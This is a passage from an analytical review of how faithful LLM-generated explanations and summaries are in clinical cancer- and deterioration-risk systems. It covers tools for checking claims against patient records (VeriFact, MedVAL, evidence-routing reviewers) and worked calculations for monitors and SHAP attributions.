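A summary is also likely to leave out rare reasons. Suppose that in 15 out of 1,000 upgrades, a worker had mistaken a husband's smoking for the patient's. Anyone checking the system would want to know, but a model asked for the main reasons would rightly omit it. The theme analysis has the same weakness. A theme present in 1% of documents has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100, and a limit of five themes excludes the sixth however common it is. Pham and colleagues deliberately remove infrequent topics, and advise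 users to try several thresholds in case an important topic is lost.

Studies of interviews support this. *Evaluating ChatGPT in Qualitative Thematic Analysis With Human Researchers* (2025) compared ChatGPT with experienced researchers on 30 Japanese interviews about memorable moments in clinical care. Both consistently identified the themes that occurred in at least 25 interviews but were less consistent about themes that occurred in fewer than nine. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), human researchers found three themes that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o's themes were more general.

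Summaries also tend to lose the limits on a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion: dropping a quantity, so that a finding about some patients becomes a finding about patients in general; changing the past tense to the present; and turning a description into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. ChatGPT-4o's summaries of those abstracts contained one in 65 cases, and in 80 when the prompt told it not to introduce inaccuracies. The same instruction reduced the number for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 31 to 24, so the instruction's effect depends on the model. Dropping a quantity was the most frequent change.

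Peters and Chin-Yee also had expert summaries of 100 full medical articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'. One possible cause, according to *Generics in science communication* (2026), is that models treat unquantified claims as more credible than they should. GPT-5 was not among the ten models, and its rate may be lower. But the results are a reason to check whether an instruction such as "do not introduce outside knowledge" works.

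In the transition summary, GPT-5 described reasons as "commonly" or "more often" present without giving a number. Using such words correctly requires some tally across many rationales. Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *Oolong* by giving models long lists of short, easily classified texts and asking, for instance, which category was the most frequent. Scores fell as the inputs grew longer, and most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. The models could classify the individual texts well enough but had difficulty finding the relevant ones and combining the results.

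How far this applies to TrajOnco depends on how many rationales GPT-5 processed at once. At 100 tokens each, 1,875 rationales would total almost 190,000 tokens. Sorting them first by age band and transition type would make each batch much shorter and the tally more reliable.

Even if a summary correctly says that rationales for upgrades "commonly" mention a factor, they still need to be compared with rationales written when the level stayed the same. If 60% of the rationales in each group mention smoking, then smoking doesn't distinguish upgrades. TrajOnco's workers write a rationale for every segment, whether or not the level changes, so this comparison is possible.

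### What a summariser can add

GPT-5 can list the risk factors for lung cancer without reading any rationales. If a batch of rationales were vague or too long to tally, it could fill the gaps with those factors, and the summary would look like a finding about the rationales.

*Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* (Hill, Dahil and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often models add or miss things. Two blinded human analysts and three systems (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and a ChatGPT-based tool for qualitative research) analysed the transcript of a two-hour discussion in which seven people with long-term conditions talked about a proposed AI health tool. When the systems devised their own themes, only 2 of the 168 passages they cited failed to support the theme. The average error rate was 12.4% when partial matches were counted, along with remarks by the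 researchers running the discussion, which the systems were supposed to ignore.

Omissions were far more common. Given ten themes to look for, the systems found about 30% of the instances that an expert panel had marked, and the human analysts found about 34%. The systems agreed with the panel on 93.5% of all judgements, but on average a theme applied to only 7.8% of the passages, so someone who marked nothing would have agreed about 92% of the time.

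The systems also included AI in themes drawn from remarks that had little to do with it. Hill and colleagues warn that a model can reproduce the usual ways of talking about a widely discussed topic, and so appear to agree with human analysts more than it would on an unfamiliar one. This could also happen with reasons about lung cancer risk, because the causes of lung cancer are among the most widely discussed topics in medicine.

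Other studies found that models invented material. In *Advancing the science of qualitative patient preference assessment using large language models* (2026), a model given only retrieved excerpts produced a theme that was absent from the human analysis of the same interviews. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research* (2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT-4o reproduced the themes that human analysts had found in a large set of free-text answers, but fabricated some quotations and merged some separate themes.

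Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, measured additions more exactly by using documents whose main points were known in advance. They asked five models to summarise the information on a given topic in two to ten documents. On average, up to 45% of the points in summaries of news articles, and up to 75% in summaries of conversations, matched none of the known points. Many of these were off topic, repetitive or too generic to count, and not all were inventions. When the prompt asked only for points that several documents shared, which is closer to asking for the main reasons, the error rate rose by about 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations. These models are now old, and GPT-5 would probably do better. The rise is more relevant here, because it suggests that finding what many texts have in common is harder than summarising them.

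### Does agreement with medical knowledge validate the reasons?

Zeng and colleagues say they validated TrajOnco's summaries and themes through human evaluation and clinical knowledge. The human evaluation was the audit of 113 events. Their argument from clinical knowledge is that, because the themes match established risk factors, the system must be picking up real signals and reasoning about them sensibly.

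The strength of this argument depends on how likely the match would be if the rationales were unfaithful, and there is good reason to think it very likely. Zeng and colleagues prompted the workers to discard everything except clinical matters relevant to the cancer. They deliberately put no specialist knowledge about each cancer into the prompts and relied on what the model had learned in training. A worker therefore searches the record for things it already associates with lung cancer, so we should expect the results to resemble a textbook.

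Models can produce such lists without seeing any patient data. In *LLM-Select*, Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024) gave models only the names of the available variables, such as "blood pressure", and the outcome to predict, such as "heart failure". GPT-4 picked the most predictive variables about as well as LASSO, a standard statistical method that needs training data.

Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change a belief. Let F mean that the rationales are faithful and A that they agree with medical knowledge. Suppose, purely for illustration, that agreement is 95% likely if the rationales are faithful and 90% likely if they are not, and that we start out undecided:

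```
P(F | A) = P(A | F) P(F) / [P(A | F) P(F) + P(A | not F) P(not F)]
         = 0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5)
         ≈ 0.51
```

Observing agreement raises the probability from 50% to 51%. The themes matched medical knowledge for many cancers, which raises it further, but by much less than independent tests would, because the same models with the same medical knowledge produced the themes for all 15 types of cancer. If the 15 types were independent tests with these same probabilities, agreement on every one would raise the figure to 69%.

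Disagreement would have been more informative, because with the same numbers, a set of rationales that contradicted medical knowledge would have lowered the probability from 50% to 33%. The comparison is therefore useful as a screen for gross failures, and TrajOnco passed it.

Anyone defending the argument from agreement has to dispute the 90%. If unfaithful rationales would match medical knowledge only half the time, agreement would raise the probability that the rationales are faithful to 66%, which is a real gain. An experiment could measure the match rate by assigning risk levels to patients at random, having the model write a rationale for each one, and checking how often the resulting themes match medical knowledge. Those rationales would all be unfaithful, because the levels were set by chance. Zeng and colleagues report no such experiment.

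### Checks on the summary itself

Several easy checks could show whether GPT-5's summary reflects the workers' rationales. Zeng and colleagues report none of them for the transition summary, though other researchers have tried similar checks on other kinds of text.

The simplest way to summarise the rationales is to have a model label each one separately and an ordinary program count the labels for upgrades, downgrades and unchanged levels. TrajOnco's theme analysis already works this way for events, and Bertsch and colleagues note that the same approach could in theory solve their artificial counting tasks. Using it on the reasons given for risk-level transitions is so far only a proposal.

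People would need to label a sample by hand to check the model's labels. In the study by Hill and colleagues, the systems found 30% of true instances and wrongly marked 2% of the rest. At those rates, a reason present in 400 of 1,000 rationales would be counted about 132 times. A reason present in 10 would be counted about 23 times, and 20 of those would be mistakes. Short written rationales are easier to label than a group conversation, so the real errors should be smaller, but counts of rare reasons would still be the least reliable.

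Another proposal is to swap the labels, so that GPT-5 receives the rationales for downgrades under the heading "upgrades" and vice versa. The experimenter would first have to delete phrases that reveal the direction, such as "risk increased". If GPT-5 bases its summary on the text, it should list stability and giving up smoking as reasons for the supposed upgrades. If it still lists new nodules and worsening symptoms, it is relying on prior associations with upgrades instead of the text.

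*Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (2025) describes a related test of whether two groups of documents differ. A language model receives documents with their group labels and predicts the group of documents it hasn't seen. The researchers then shuffle the true labels many times and check whether the model's accuracy is unusually high on the real labels compared with the shuffled ones. For TrajOnco, this would show whether the rationales for upgrades and downgrades differ, but not whether GPT-5 described the difference correctly.

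The experimenter could also plant a false reason. One version would add "exposure to asbestos" to a tenth of the upgrade rationales, and another would add "recently adopted a dog" to the same tenth. A summariser that selects reasons by frequency should include both or neither. If only the asbestos appears in the summary, GPT-5 is selecting reasons by medical plausibility. Repeating the test at 2%, 5% and 30% would show how common a reason has to be before GPT-5 mentions it. In a comparable test, Belem and colleagues measured the share of known points that each summary recovered, and found that it generally fell as the number of documents grew. I know of no version that uses clinical rationales.

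Finally, one could ask for the summary and supply no rationales. Belem and colleagues came close by asking for summaries of topics that the documents never discussed. GPT-4o wrote one about 44% of the time, although they had told it to answer "No insights found" in such cases. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked more recent models about images that they had not attached. Every leading model they tested, including GPT-5, confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. In a separate test with medical images, the diagnoses Gemini 3 Pro made up were heavily biased towards disease. Models also scored worse when told that the image was missing and asked to guess, so an experimenter testing GPT-5 should leave out the rationales without mentioning it.

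Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers with and without the input, reasoning that answers which barely change do not depend on it. If GPT-5 wrote much the same paragraph without the rationales, however, it might still have read them properly the first time, because an accurate reading and general medical knowledge could lead to the same list. But most of the published paragraph could then have been written without any patient data. The findings that appeared only in the version with rationales, such as that downgrades from high to moderate occurred in older adults, would be the ones worth checking against the workers' own text.

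## Checking the claims in a reason against the patient's record

Two reviewers compared TrajOnco's 113 events with the patients' records by hand. This is slow, so several groups have built systems that use a language model to check claims one at a time.

### From a sentence to a list of claims

The rationale for the invented 66-year-old woman was: "Risk upgraded from low to moderate. 66-year-old active smoker with a cough recorded in October and December 2024." Its second sentence contains four claims, that she is 66, that she smokes, that she had a cough in October, and that she had one in December. The first sentence is about the system, so a checker compares it with the risk levels the system gave.

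Splitting a sentence into claims matters because a sentence with three true claims and one false one has no single correct label. Splitting can also introduce errors. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital summary that listed several tests and then several conditions the tests had ruled out. When a model split it into claims, one claim said that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eyes.

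The next step is to find the entries that bear on each claim. For smoking, a search for "smoker" isn't enough, because the evidence may be a diagnosis of nicotine dependence or a prescription for patches. The checker then labels the claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed. Here are some claims that a rationale about this woman could contain:

| Claim | Relevant entries | Label |
|---|---|---|
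| She smokes | A pack a day, March 2023 | Supported |
| She has never smoked | A pack a day, March 2023 | Contradicted |
| She has coughed up blood | None | Not addressed |
| Her cough is getting worse | Cough in October and December 2024, severity not given | Not addressed |

Claims about dates and trends need a separate check. By December 2024 the smoking entry was 21 months old, so "active smoker" is correct only if she hadn't quit since. A careful checker would accept "smoker as of March 2023" and mark it as an assumption that she still smoked. Her doctor recorded a cough twice, but the entries don't show that it lasted from October to December. A claim that it was getting worse would need two comparable descriptions of the cough.

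### VeriFact: comparing text with the notes

VeriFact automates these steps for summaries of hospital stays. It uses Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to split the summary and the patient's notes into short statements. For each statement in the summary, a search program retrieves up to 50 related statements from the notes. Llama then acts as the judge model and labels the summary statement Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed. "Not Supported" includes statements that the notes contradict or only partly support.

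In one example, a summary attributed a patient's intubation to worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, staff had intubated him for a procedure, so VeriFact labelled the claim Not Supported. Checking only whether events happened would miss this kind of error.

Chung and colleagues tested the system on 100 patients, each with one summary by a doctor and one by Llama. Three clinicians labelled each of the 13,290 statements drawn from these summaries, which took 1,618 hours, or almost two and a half minutes per label. The majority label served as the correct answer, and further reviewers settled three-way disagreements.

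On the summaries by Llama, VeriFact matched the correct answer for 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single claims. Two clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of the sentences and 88.5% of the claims. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at this task, but the two sets of figures aren't comparable, because a majority vote is less erratic than one clinician's label. A fairer comparison would ask how often a single clinician matches the majority, and the published figures allow an estimate. If u is the share of statements on which all three clinicians agree, and the rest split two to one, then

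```
agreement between two clinicians:   A = u + (1 − u)/3
agreement with the majority:        M = u + 2(1 − u)/3 = (1 + A)/2
```

This gives about 92% for sentences and 94% for single claims. VeriFact therefore did about as well as one clinician on sentences and worse on single claims. The estimate somewhat overstates the clinicians' performance, since each clinician's own vote helped decide the majority.

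The clinicians often disagreed about which claims lacked support. Among single claims from Llama's summaries that at least one clinician had labelled Not Supported, any two clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. When three clinicians split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, which gives 33%, so they were rarely unanimous that a claim was unsupported. The correct labels are therefore least certain for unsupported claims, which a checker most needs to catch.

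VeriFact also tended to choose Not Supported where clinicians chose Not Addressed. This was most noticeable with the doctors' own summaries, where agreement rose to about 79% once the two labels were merged. Those doctors knew things that the available notes did not contain. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) explain in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* that the database has no notes from ordinary wards, the emergency department or outpatient visits, so a claim that the notes don't address may still be true.

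VeriFact may also be weak at checking timing, which matters for risk transitions. It did no better when the retrieved statements were dated and in chronological order. Chung and colleagues suggest that the judge made little use of time, but perhaps most statements about a single hospital stay can be judged without dates. Either way, the test gives little assurance that VeriFact would catch timing errors, which Zeng and colleagues found in 5 of TrajOnco's 113 events.

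VeriFact also treats the record as true. If a doctor enters a wrong diagnosis and later corrects it, the original note stays in the record, and VeriFact can retrieve it as support for a false claim.

### MedVAL: grading how dangerous the errors are

An error in a date may be harmless or may change a patient's treatment. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) introduced MedVAL, which trains judge models to tell the difference. The judge compares a generated text with its source material, lists the errors and grades the text from 1 (no risk) to 4 (high risk). This grade is separate from the patient's own risk level. Text graded 1 or 2 can be used without expert review, but an expert has to review or rewrite text graded 3 or 4.

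The training needs no labels from doctors. GPT-4o writes a clean text and a second one with errors of a chosen severity δ, which is 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. It then grades both texts on the same scale. If a is its grade for the clean text and b its grade for the other, the consistency score is

```
1 − [a² + (b − δ)² + (b − a − δ)²] / 6
```

The bracket can be at most 6, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Aali and colleagues kept examples that scored at least 0.9 and trained other models on them. An example can pass this filter even if the intended severity of its errors differs from the graded severity. Suppose GPT-4o writes errors intended to need expert review (δ = 0.67), then grades the clean text 0 and the faulty text 0.33 (review is optional). The example scores 0.96 and stays in the training set, although the two steps give different answers about whether the text is safe.

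Twelve physicians graded 840 generated texts for comparison. One text summarized a chest X-ray report that described no sign of pneumonia, but the summary included the words "Suggestive of pneumonia", and a physician gave it the worst grade. A judge model without the training graded the summary low risk and flagged a correct sentence instead.

Training raised five models' average F1 score for telling safe texts from unsafe ones from 66% to 83%. F1 is high only if a model catches most unsafe texts and raises few false alarms. Most of the gain came from one small model that had flagged only 8.6% of unsafe texts before training. The average F1 of the other four rose from 79% to 83%.

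After training, GPT-4o caught fewer of the unsafe texts (79.2%, down from 83.5%) but correctly passed more of the safe ones (90.6%, up from 86.1%). The untrained version might be the better choice for checking cancer-risk rationales, where a missed error could do more harm than a false alarm. The physicians did not fully agree on which texts were safe, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.754, where 1 is perfect agreement. On the 90 texts that several physicians had graded, GPT-4o was statistically no worse than a single physician, within a margin of 5 F1 points.

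Fabricated claims made up 45.7% of the errors the physicians found, missing claims 14.0% and incorrect recommendations 12.6%. The prompts asked for errors in about three quarters of the texts, so these figures reflect the test's design more than ordinary use. The list of error types is still useful, because a rationale for a transition could easily contain two of them. A "false comparison" is a comparison that the source doesn't support, and a "missing comparison" is the omission of a change over time.

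MedVAL would need adapting for a system like TrajOnco. Its longest test inputs averaged about 1,500 tokens, while a TrajOnco worker reads up to 16,000 tokens of record. MedVAL would also need to compare each rationale with the original record, because comparing it only with the worker's input would miss any mistake repeated from the previous worker's summary.

### A reviewer that reads the reason before the score is final

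VeriFact and MedVAL check finished text. In *Structured Evidence Routing for Incident Risk Prediction from Multimodal Longitudinal EHRs*, Agarwal, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) instead put a reviewer inside the prediction process, where its objections can still change the score.

Their system has three parts, all prompted language models. A router reads the whole record and writes a short summary. A predictor, which is not given the record, queries the router for particular evidence, such as blood sugar results with their dates. It then writes a risk score, the evidence for and against it, and a short rationale. A reviewer reads this assessment along with the predictor's questions and the router's answers.

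The reviewer looks for unsupported claims, mismatched dates, and cases where the patient already has the disease the system is meant to predict. It can send the predictor back for more evidence, and this repeats until the reviewer accepts the assessment or the system reaches a set limit. The reviewer's prompt favours leaving a coherent assessment unchanged and allows large changes to the score only for clear errors.

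Agarwal and colleagues tested the effect of removing the reviewer from the system for predicting pancreatic cancer. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.84, with an uncertainty of about 0.03 on each figure, so the drop could easily be due to chance. AUROC also measures only how well the system ranks patients, and a reviewer could remove many false statements without changing the ranking, or improve the ranking while leaving false statements in place. Counting the unsupported claims before and after review would have tested their accuracy more directly, but the paper reports no such count.

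The reviewer also can't see the record. If the router misses a 2019 scan, neither the predictor nor the reviewer has access to it, and a claim that a finding is new will pass.

### New findings and missing scans

A transition is a claim about change, so it is harder to check than a single fact. One entry is enough to show that a patient has a lung nodule, but to show that the nodule is new, a checker has to search all the earlier entries, find no nodule, and confirm that someone had looked for one.

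Suppose the 66-year-old's record has a third part, covering 2025. A chest scan in May shows a 6 mm nodule, and the model raises her level to high because of a "new 6 mm lung nodule". Later in the year it lowers the level to moderate, citing "no progression on imaging". Whether these reasons have record support depends on entries that the rationales don't mention:

| Reason given | What else the record contains | Label |
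|---|---|---|
| New nodule | A 2021 chest scan with clear lungs | Supported |
| New nodule | A 2021 chest scan with the same nodule | Contradicted |
| New nodule | No earlier chest scan | Not addressed |
| No progression | A November scan, nodule still 6 mm | Supported |
| No progression | A November scan, nodule now 9 mm | Contradicted |
| No progression | No scan after May | Not addressed |

If there was no earlier scan, the nodule is new to the record but may have been in her lung for years. Her smoking also first appears in the record in March 2023, but a woman in her sixties who smokes a pack a day has probably smoked for decades. Raising her level was reasonable because the record now included important new information, but a doctor would be mistaken to conclude from the upgrade that her risk had recently risen.

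A poor search is also unusually likely to cause errors when checking a claim that a finding is new. Suppose a search finds each relevant entry 90% of the time, independently of the others. If three entries mention smoking, the search will miss all three only one time in a thousand. But if a single old scan mentions the nodule, the search will miss it one time in ten, and each time the checker will wrongly accept that the nodule is new. VeriFact's labels improved when Chung and colleagues raised the number of retrieved statements from 5 to 50, and they were still improving at 50. For coded entries, an ordinary program that lists every mention of a nodule in date order would be safer than a search for the most similar statements.

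When a model downgrades a patient's risk level, it may mistake a missing scan for a reassuring one. A patient who skipped her follow-up scan has no record of a growing nodule, and neither does a patient whose scan showed no growth. VeriFact is weak at making this distinction. Merging its two negative labels improves its agreement with clinicians, but it would put a nodule that had grown in the same category as one that nobody had rescanned.

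TrajOnco is particularly vulnerable to this problem. GPT-5's summary of TrajOnco's rationales lists "no progression on scans" among the reasons for downgrades in older adults, yet the system received no imaging reports. Some coded entries may have described a scan's result. If none did, a worker could only infer that a nodule was stable from the lack of a new diagnosis, and the record of a patient who missed her scan would also lack one.

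Agarwal and colleagues prompt the predictor to treat missing tests as missing evidence, not as negative findings, but they don't report how often it does so. A checker could enforce this rule by rejecting any claim of stability that doesn't cite two dated examinations found in the patient's record.

### True claims that leave out the other side

Suppose the woman's record also contained a clear chest scan from November 2024 and a note attributing her cough to a new blood pressure drug. Every claim in the original rationale would still be true, but a doctor who read only the rationale would be more worried than one who read the whole record.

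*VeriFact* acknowledges as a limitation that its system can't detect missing statements, because it checks only the statements a text contains. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a paper on hospital discharge summaries, counts missing statements as errors of omission, separate from false or invented statements. MedVAL also checks for omissions, but only against the material the text came from.

To find omissions, a checker has to start from the record and look for what the rationale leaves out. This is harder than checking stated claims because most omissions are harmless. A two-sentence rationale has to leave out nearly everything in a record of several thousand entries. The checker needs a rule for which omissions matter, such as counting any missing finding that would lead a clinician to choose a different level. Clinicians will disagree about some of those findings, so a count of omissions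 depends more on judgement than a count of false claims does.

A simpler remedy is to ask for the opposing evidence, which the predictor in Agarwal and colleagues' system must list in a separate field. If that field is empty but the record contains a clear chest scan, the omission is easy to spot. However, the predictor can list only what the router has retrieved, so it may leave out a scan because it never requested scans.

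Filling in that field makes a rationale more balanced, but not necessarily more faithful. If the clear scan had no effect on the level, a rationale that leaves it out may describe the computation accurately, and one that discusses it at length may mislead readers into thinking the scan affected the level.

### What a passed check leaves open

A failed check can be evidence about faithfulness. In *Retrieving Evidence from EHRs with LLMs*, Ahsan, McInerney and colleagues (2023) asked two older models whether a patient had or was at risk of a given condition, and asked for the evidence only if the answer was yes. Radiologists then checked whether the evidence was in the patient's notes and, separately, whether it was relevant. On average, 9.4% of the evidence from one model and 4.9% from the other was not in the notes.

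Some of the invented findings were medically plausible. For a patient with suspected demyelination, the loss of the insulating layer around nerve fibres, one model cited damage to the fibres themselves. Such damage often accompanies demyelination, but the patient's notes did not mention any. Unless the model misread another entry, the damage could not have led it to answer yes, so it must have come up with that reason afterwards.

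A passed check does not show that the stated reason affected the risk level. VeriFact could reject septic shock as the reason for the intubation because nurses had recorded the real one. Nobody records why a model raised a risk level, so nothing in the 66-year-old's record could confirm or refute the claim that her smoking was the cause. The record can confirm that she smokes and had a cough, but finding out whether either fact changed the level requires running the model on an altered record.

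In some systems, an explanation can match the patient's record even though it played no part in computing the risk score. In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers compared 100 written explanations of patients' risk with the patients' records, and both judged 99 of them accurate. A separate statistical model had computed every score before the language model wrote the explanations.

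## Systems that write the explanation after the risk has been computed

Ahmed and colleagues had a separate program compute the risk before a language model explained it, so researchers can compare the explanation with how the program reached the score. TrajOnco's workers also give the risk level before the reason, but the same language model produces both, so there is no separate calculation to compare the reason with.

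### A ward monitor with published formulas

*Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents* (Subaharan, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that monitors patients on a surgical ward and uses fixed formulas to decide every hour whether to escalate their care. A language model with 7 billion parameters, which the researchers did not train further, then writes a clinical note to fit the decision.

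The formulas use four vital signs: mean arterial pressure (MAP), blood oxygen saturation (SpO₂), breathing rate (RR) and temperature (T). They also use the patient's mental status and urine output. The program computes stability S, urgency U and control margin C, which represents the patient's remaining reserve, and combines them into an "escalation pressure" E:

```
S = max(0, 1 − 0.3[MAP < 75] − 0.3[SpO₂ < 94] − 0.2[RR > 22] − 0.2[T ≥ 38.3])
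U = min(1, 0.4[MAP < 75] + 0.3[SpO₂ < 94] + 0.2[RR > 22] + 0.1[T ≥ 38.3])
C = 1 − 0.4[abnormal mental status] − 0.4[reduced urine output]
E = 0.4(1 − S) + 0.4U + 0.2(1 − C)
```

Each condition in square brackets equals 1 if true and 0 if false. The program recommends conservative management when E is below 0.4, heightened vigilance from 0.4 up to 0.6, and escalation at 0.6 or above.

Suppose a patient has an arterial pressure of 70 mmHg, an oxygen saturation of 93% and a breathing rate of 24 a minute, with everything else normal and no earlier readings:

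```
S = 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.2
U = 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2     = 0.9
C = 1
E = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.68
```

The program escalates. Arterial pressure contributed 0.28 to E, oxygen 0.24 and breathing 0.16. Removing any one of them would have lowered E to 0.52 or less, so the decision depended on all three. No such breakdown is available when TrajOnco raises a patient's risk level.

The formulas also rule out some reasons that a doctor would find natural. An arterial pressure of 74 counts the same as one of 45, so a note that attributed the decision to how far the pressure had fallen would be wrong. If the patient were also confused, that would add only 0.08 to a total already above the threshold, though a note might well begin with the confusion because new confusion is alarming.

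### The same readings can lead to a different action

The version above has no memory. Subaharan and colleagues compare it with two versions that combine the new values of S, U and C, written together as r, with a running state z. The program then uses z to calculate E. The "first-order" version takes 30% of the new values and 70% of the old state. The "second-order" version adds a velocity v, which keeps the state moving in the direction it was already going:

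```
ẑ = α r + (1 − α) z_prev
v = 0.6(ẑ − z_prev) + 0.4 v_prev
z = ẑ + v, limited to between 0 and 1
```

The rate α is 0.4 if any of the three values in r is below its counterpart in the old state, and 0.15 otherwise. If the patient above had been entirely well until then, and the abnormal readings stayed exactly the same from hour to hour, the formulas would give these results:

| Version | E in hour 1 | E in hour 2 | First escalation |
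|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.68 | 0.68 | Hour 1 |
| First-order | 0.20 | 0.35 | Hour 7 |
| Second-order | 0.44 | 0.66 | Hour 2 |

None of the patient's readings changes in hour 2, but the second-order version moves from vigilance to escalation because the abnormal readings have persisted. A note that attributed the escalation to low arterial pressure, low oxygen and fast breathing would match the record and make medical sense, but all three were already present an hour earlier. To explain the escalation, the note would have to include the fact that they had persisted. The language model receives the state along with the chosen action, so it has some of the information it would need.

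Subaharan and colleagues tested the three versions on synthetic patients. The largest change in E from one hour to the next averaged 0.38 without memory, 0.13 for the first-order version and 0.22 for the second-order one. They argue that a smoother curve lets staff see how long concern has been building. That is a reasonable argument for showing staff the curve, which comes directly from the formulas, but they did not test whether the notes described the curve correctly.

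### Does concern rise faster than it falls?

Subaharan and colleagues say that the second-order version responds faster to worsening than to improvement, so that a brief recovery does not end the alarm too soon. The update rule as printed mostly doesn't do this. Its faster rate applies when stability, control margin or urgency falls, but a fall in urgency, unlike a fall in the other two, indicates improvement. Stability and urgency depend on the same four vital signs, so when those signs return to normal, urgency falls and the faster rate applies to the recovery too.

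For the patient above, E rises from 0 to 0.435 in the first abnormal hour. If the state has settled at 0.68 and every reading then returns to normal, E drops to 0.245 in an hour, also a change of 0.435. At the slower rate the description implies, E would have dropped only to 0.517 and the patient would still have been under heightened vigilance. The rule works as described if the vital signs stay normal throughout and only mental status or urine output changes.

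The researchers' code may differ from the printed equations. If it doesn't, the system's designers described it in a way that makes clinical sense but contradicts its arithmetic. A few lines of calculation reveal the error, which a reader could not have found from the description alone.

### CARE: advice from a model that never receives the measurements

Knowing what information a language model received can also rule out some things its reasoning might be about. *CARE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts whether organ function will worsen within 12 hours in intensive care patients who seem calm and free of pain but have low blood pressure. To protect privacy, the system keeps all measurements on the hospital's side, where a local model works with the patient's data. GPT-5 runs remotely and gives general advice.

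CARE has five risk levels, from "very likely stable" to "very likely worsening". A local program assigns the first level, and the local model requests further measurements. GPT-5 receives the current level, the names of the measurements collected and the definitions of the levels. It returns a list of possible transitions, some guidance and a passage of "transition reasoning". A local program then recomputes the level from the actual values and merges the result with GPT-5's advice.

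Liu and colleagues give an example in which the patient starts at "very likely stable". GPT-5 was told that the hospital had data on arterial pressure, lactate (a sign of poor oxygen supply to the tissues), urine output and the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. It listed all four other levels as possible transitions. In its reasoning, it recommended checking for shock by looking at circulation, metabolism and the kidneys. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't include any findings from the patient.

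GPT-5 doesn't see the patient's measured values, so its transition reasoning can describe which changes of level are plausible and what kinds of evidence would justify them, but not whether this patient's lactate was high. If two patients have the same level and the same list of measurements, GPT-5 receives the same input for both, even if one has normal lactate and the other has a dangerous amount. Any difference between the two texts would come from variation between runs, so the reasoning can't explain why one patient moved up and the other did not. The level and the choice of measurements do carry a little information about the patient, because both depend on the patient's values.

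In the example, the local program recomputed the level and again got "very likely stable", because the patient met no specific threshold. The merge still raised it to "likely stable", and the stored reason is that the retrieved pattern "supported caution". Liu and colleagues describe the merge only in general terms, so a reader can't tell how much of the upgrade came from the patient's values and how much from GPT-5's list.

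An ablation suggests that the transition stage as a whole affects decisions. Without it, CARE correctly identified 41.6% of the patients who got worse, down from 52.2%, and 66.6% of those who didn't, up from 57.0%. The average of the two rates hardly changed (54.1% without the stage and 54.6% with it, where guessing gives 50%). The ablation removed GPT-5's advice and the local update together, so it doesn't show whether the wording of the reasoning mattered.

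The local program also attaches a reason to the first level: "No specific threshold met." This gives a doctor little medical information, but it correctly describes how the program chose the level. A language model asked to explain the same level would probably have mentioned that the patient was calm and free of pain.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

Unlike the ward monitor's formulas, many clinical risk models are too complex to work through by hand. XGBoost, for example, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Researchers often summarise such a model's predictions with SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP gives each input, or feature, a positive or negative number for its contribution to a particular prediction.

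The calculation compares predictions with and without each feature. Suppose a model predicts a 2% risk when it knows nothing about a patient, 6% if it knows only that she smokes, 3% if it knows only that she has a cough, and 10% if it knows both. The effect of adding each fact depends on which comes first, so SHAP averages over the possible orders:

```
smoking: [(6 − 2) + (10 − 3)] / 2 = 5.5 points
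cough:   [(3 − 2) + (10 − 6)] / 2 = 2.5 points
```

The contributions add up to 8 percentage points, the difference between 2% and 10%. An explanation that gave the cough as the main reason for this prediction would conflict with the SHAP values.

### Explaining deaths predicted in intensive care

*Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for an XGBoost model that predicts death in hospital. The data came from the first 24 hours of 2,353 intensive care stays, 8.1% of which ended in death. The model's AUROC was 0.855. Age, lowest oxygen saturation, blood urea nitrogen (a measure of kidney function), lactate and breathing rate had the most influence on its predictions overall.

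A small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, then explained the predictions for 38 patients. It received each patient's data and the predicted probability of death but not the SHAP values, so it had to infer which features had mattered. In the standalone version, it wrote the explanation in response to one prompt. In the "agentic" version, the same model interpreted the data, applied clinical guidelines, considered possible diagnoses and wrote the explanation in four successive steps.

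Zhu and colleagues discarded one standalone explanation because it referred to the patient's actual outcome. They had SHAP values for 14 of the remaining patients. For each of these, they measured the overlap between the factors in the explanation and the three features with the largest SHAP values, dividing the number of shared features by the number of distinct features in the two lists. An explanation that named three factors, one of which was among the top three SHAP features, would score 1/5, or 0.2.

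| Average score | Standalone | Agentic |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the top three SHAP features | 0.171 | 0.077 |
| Agreement with the predicted direction of risk | 92.9% | 78.6% |
| Use of clinical guidelines | 0.143 | 0.762 |
| Use of specific patient values | 0.143 | 0.236 |
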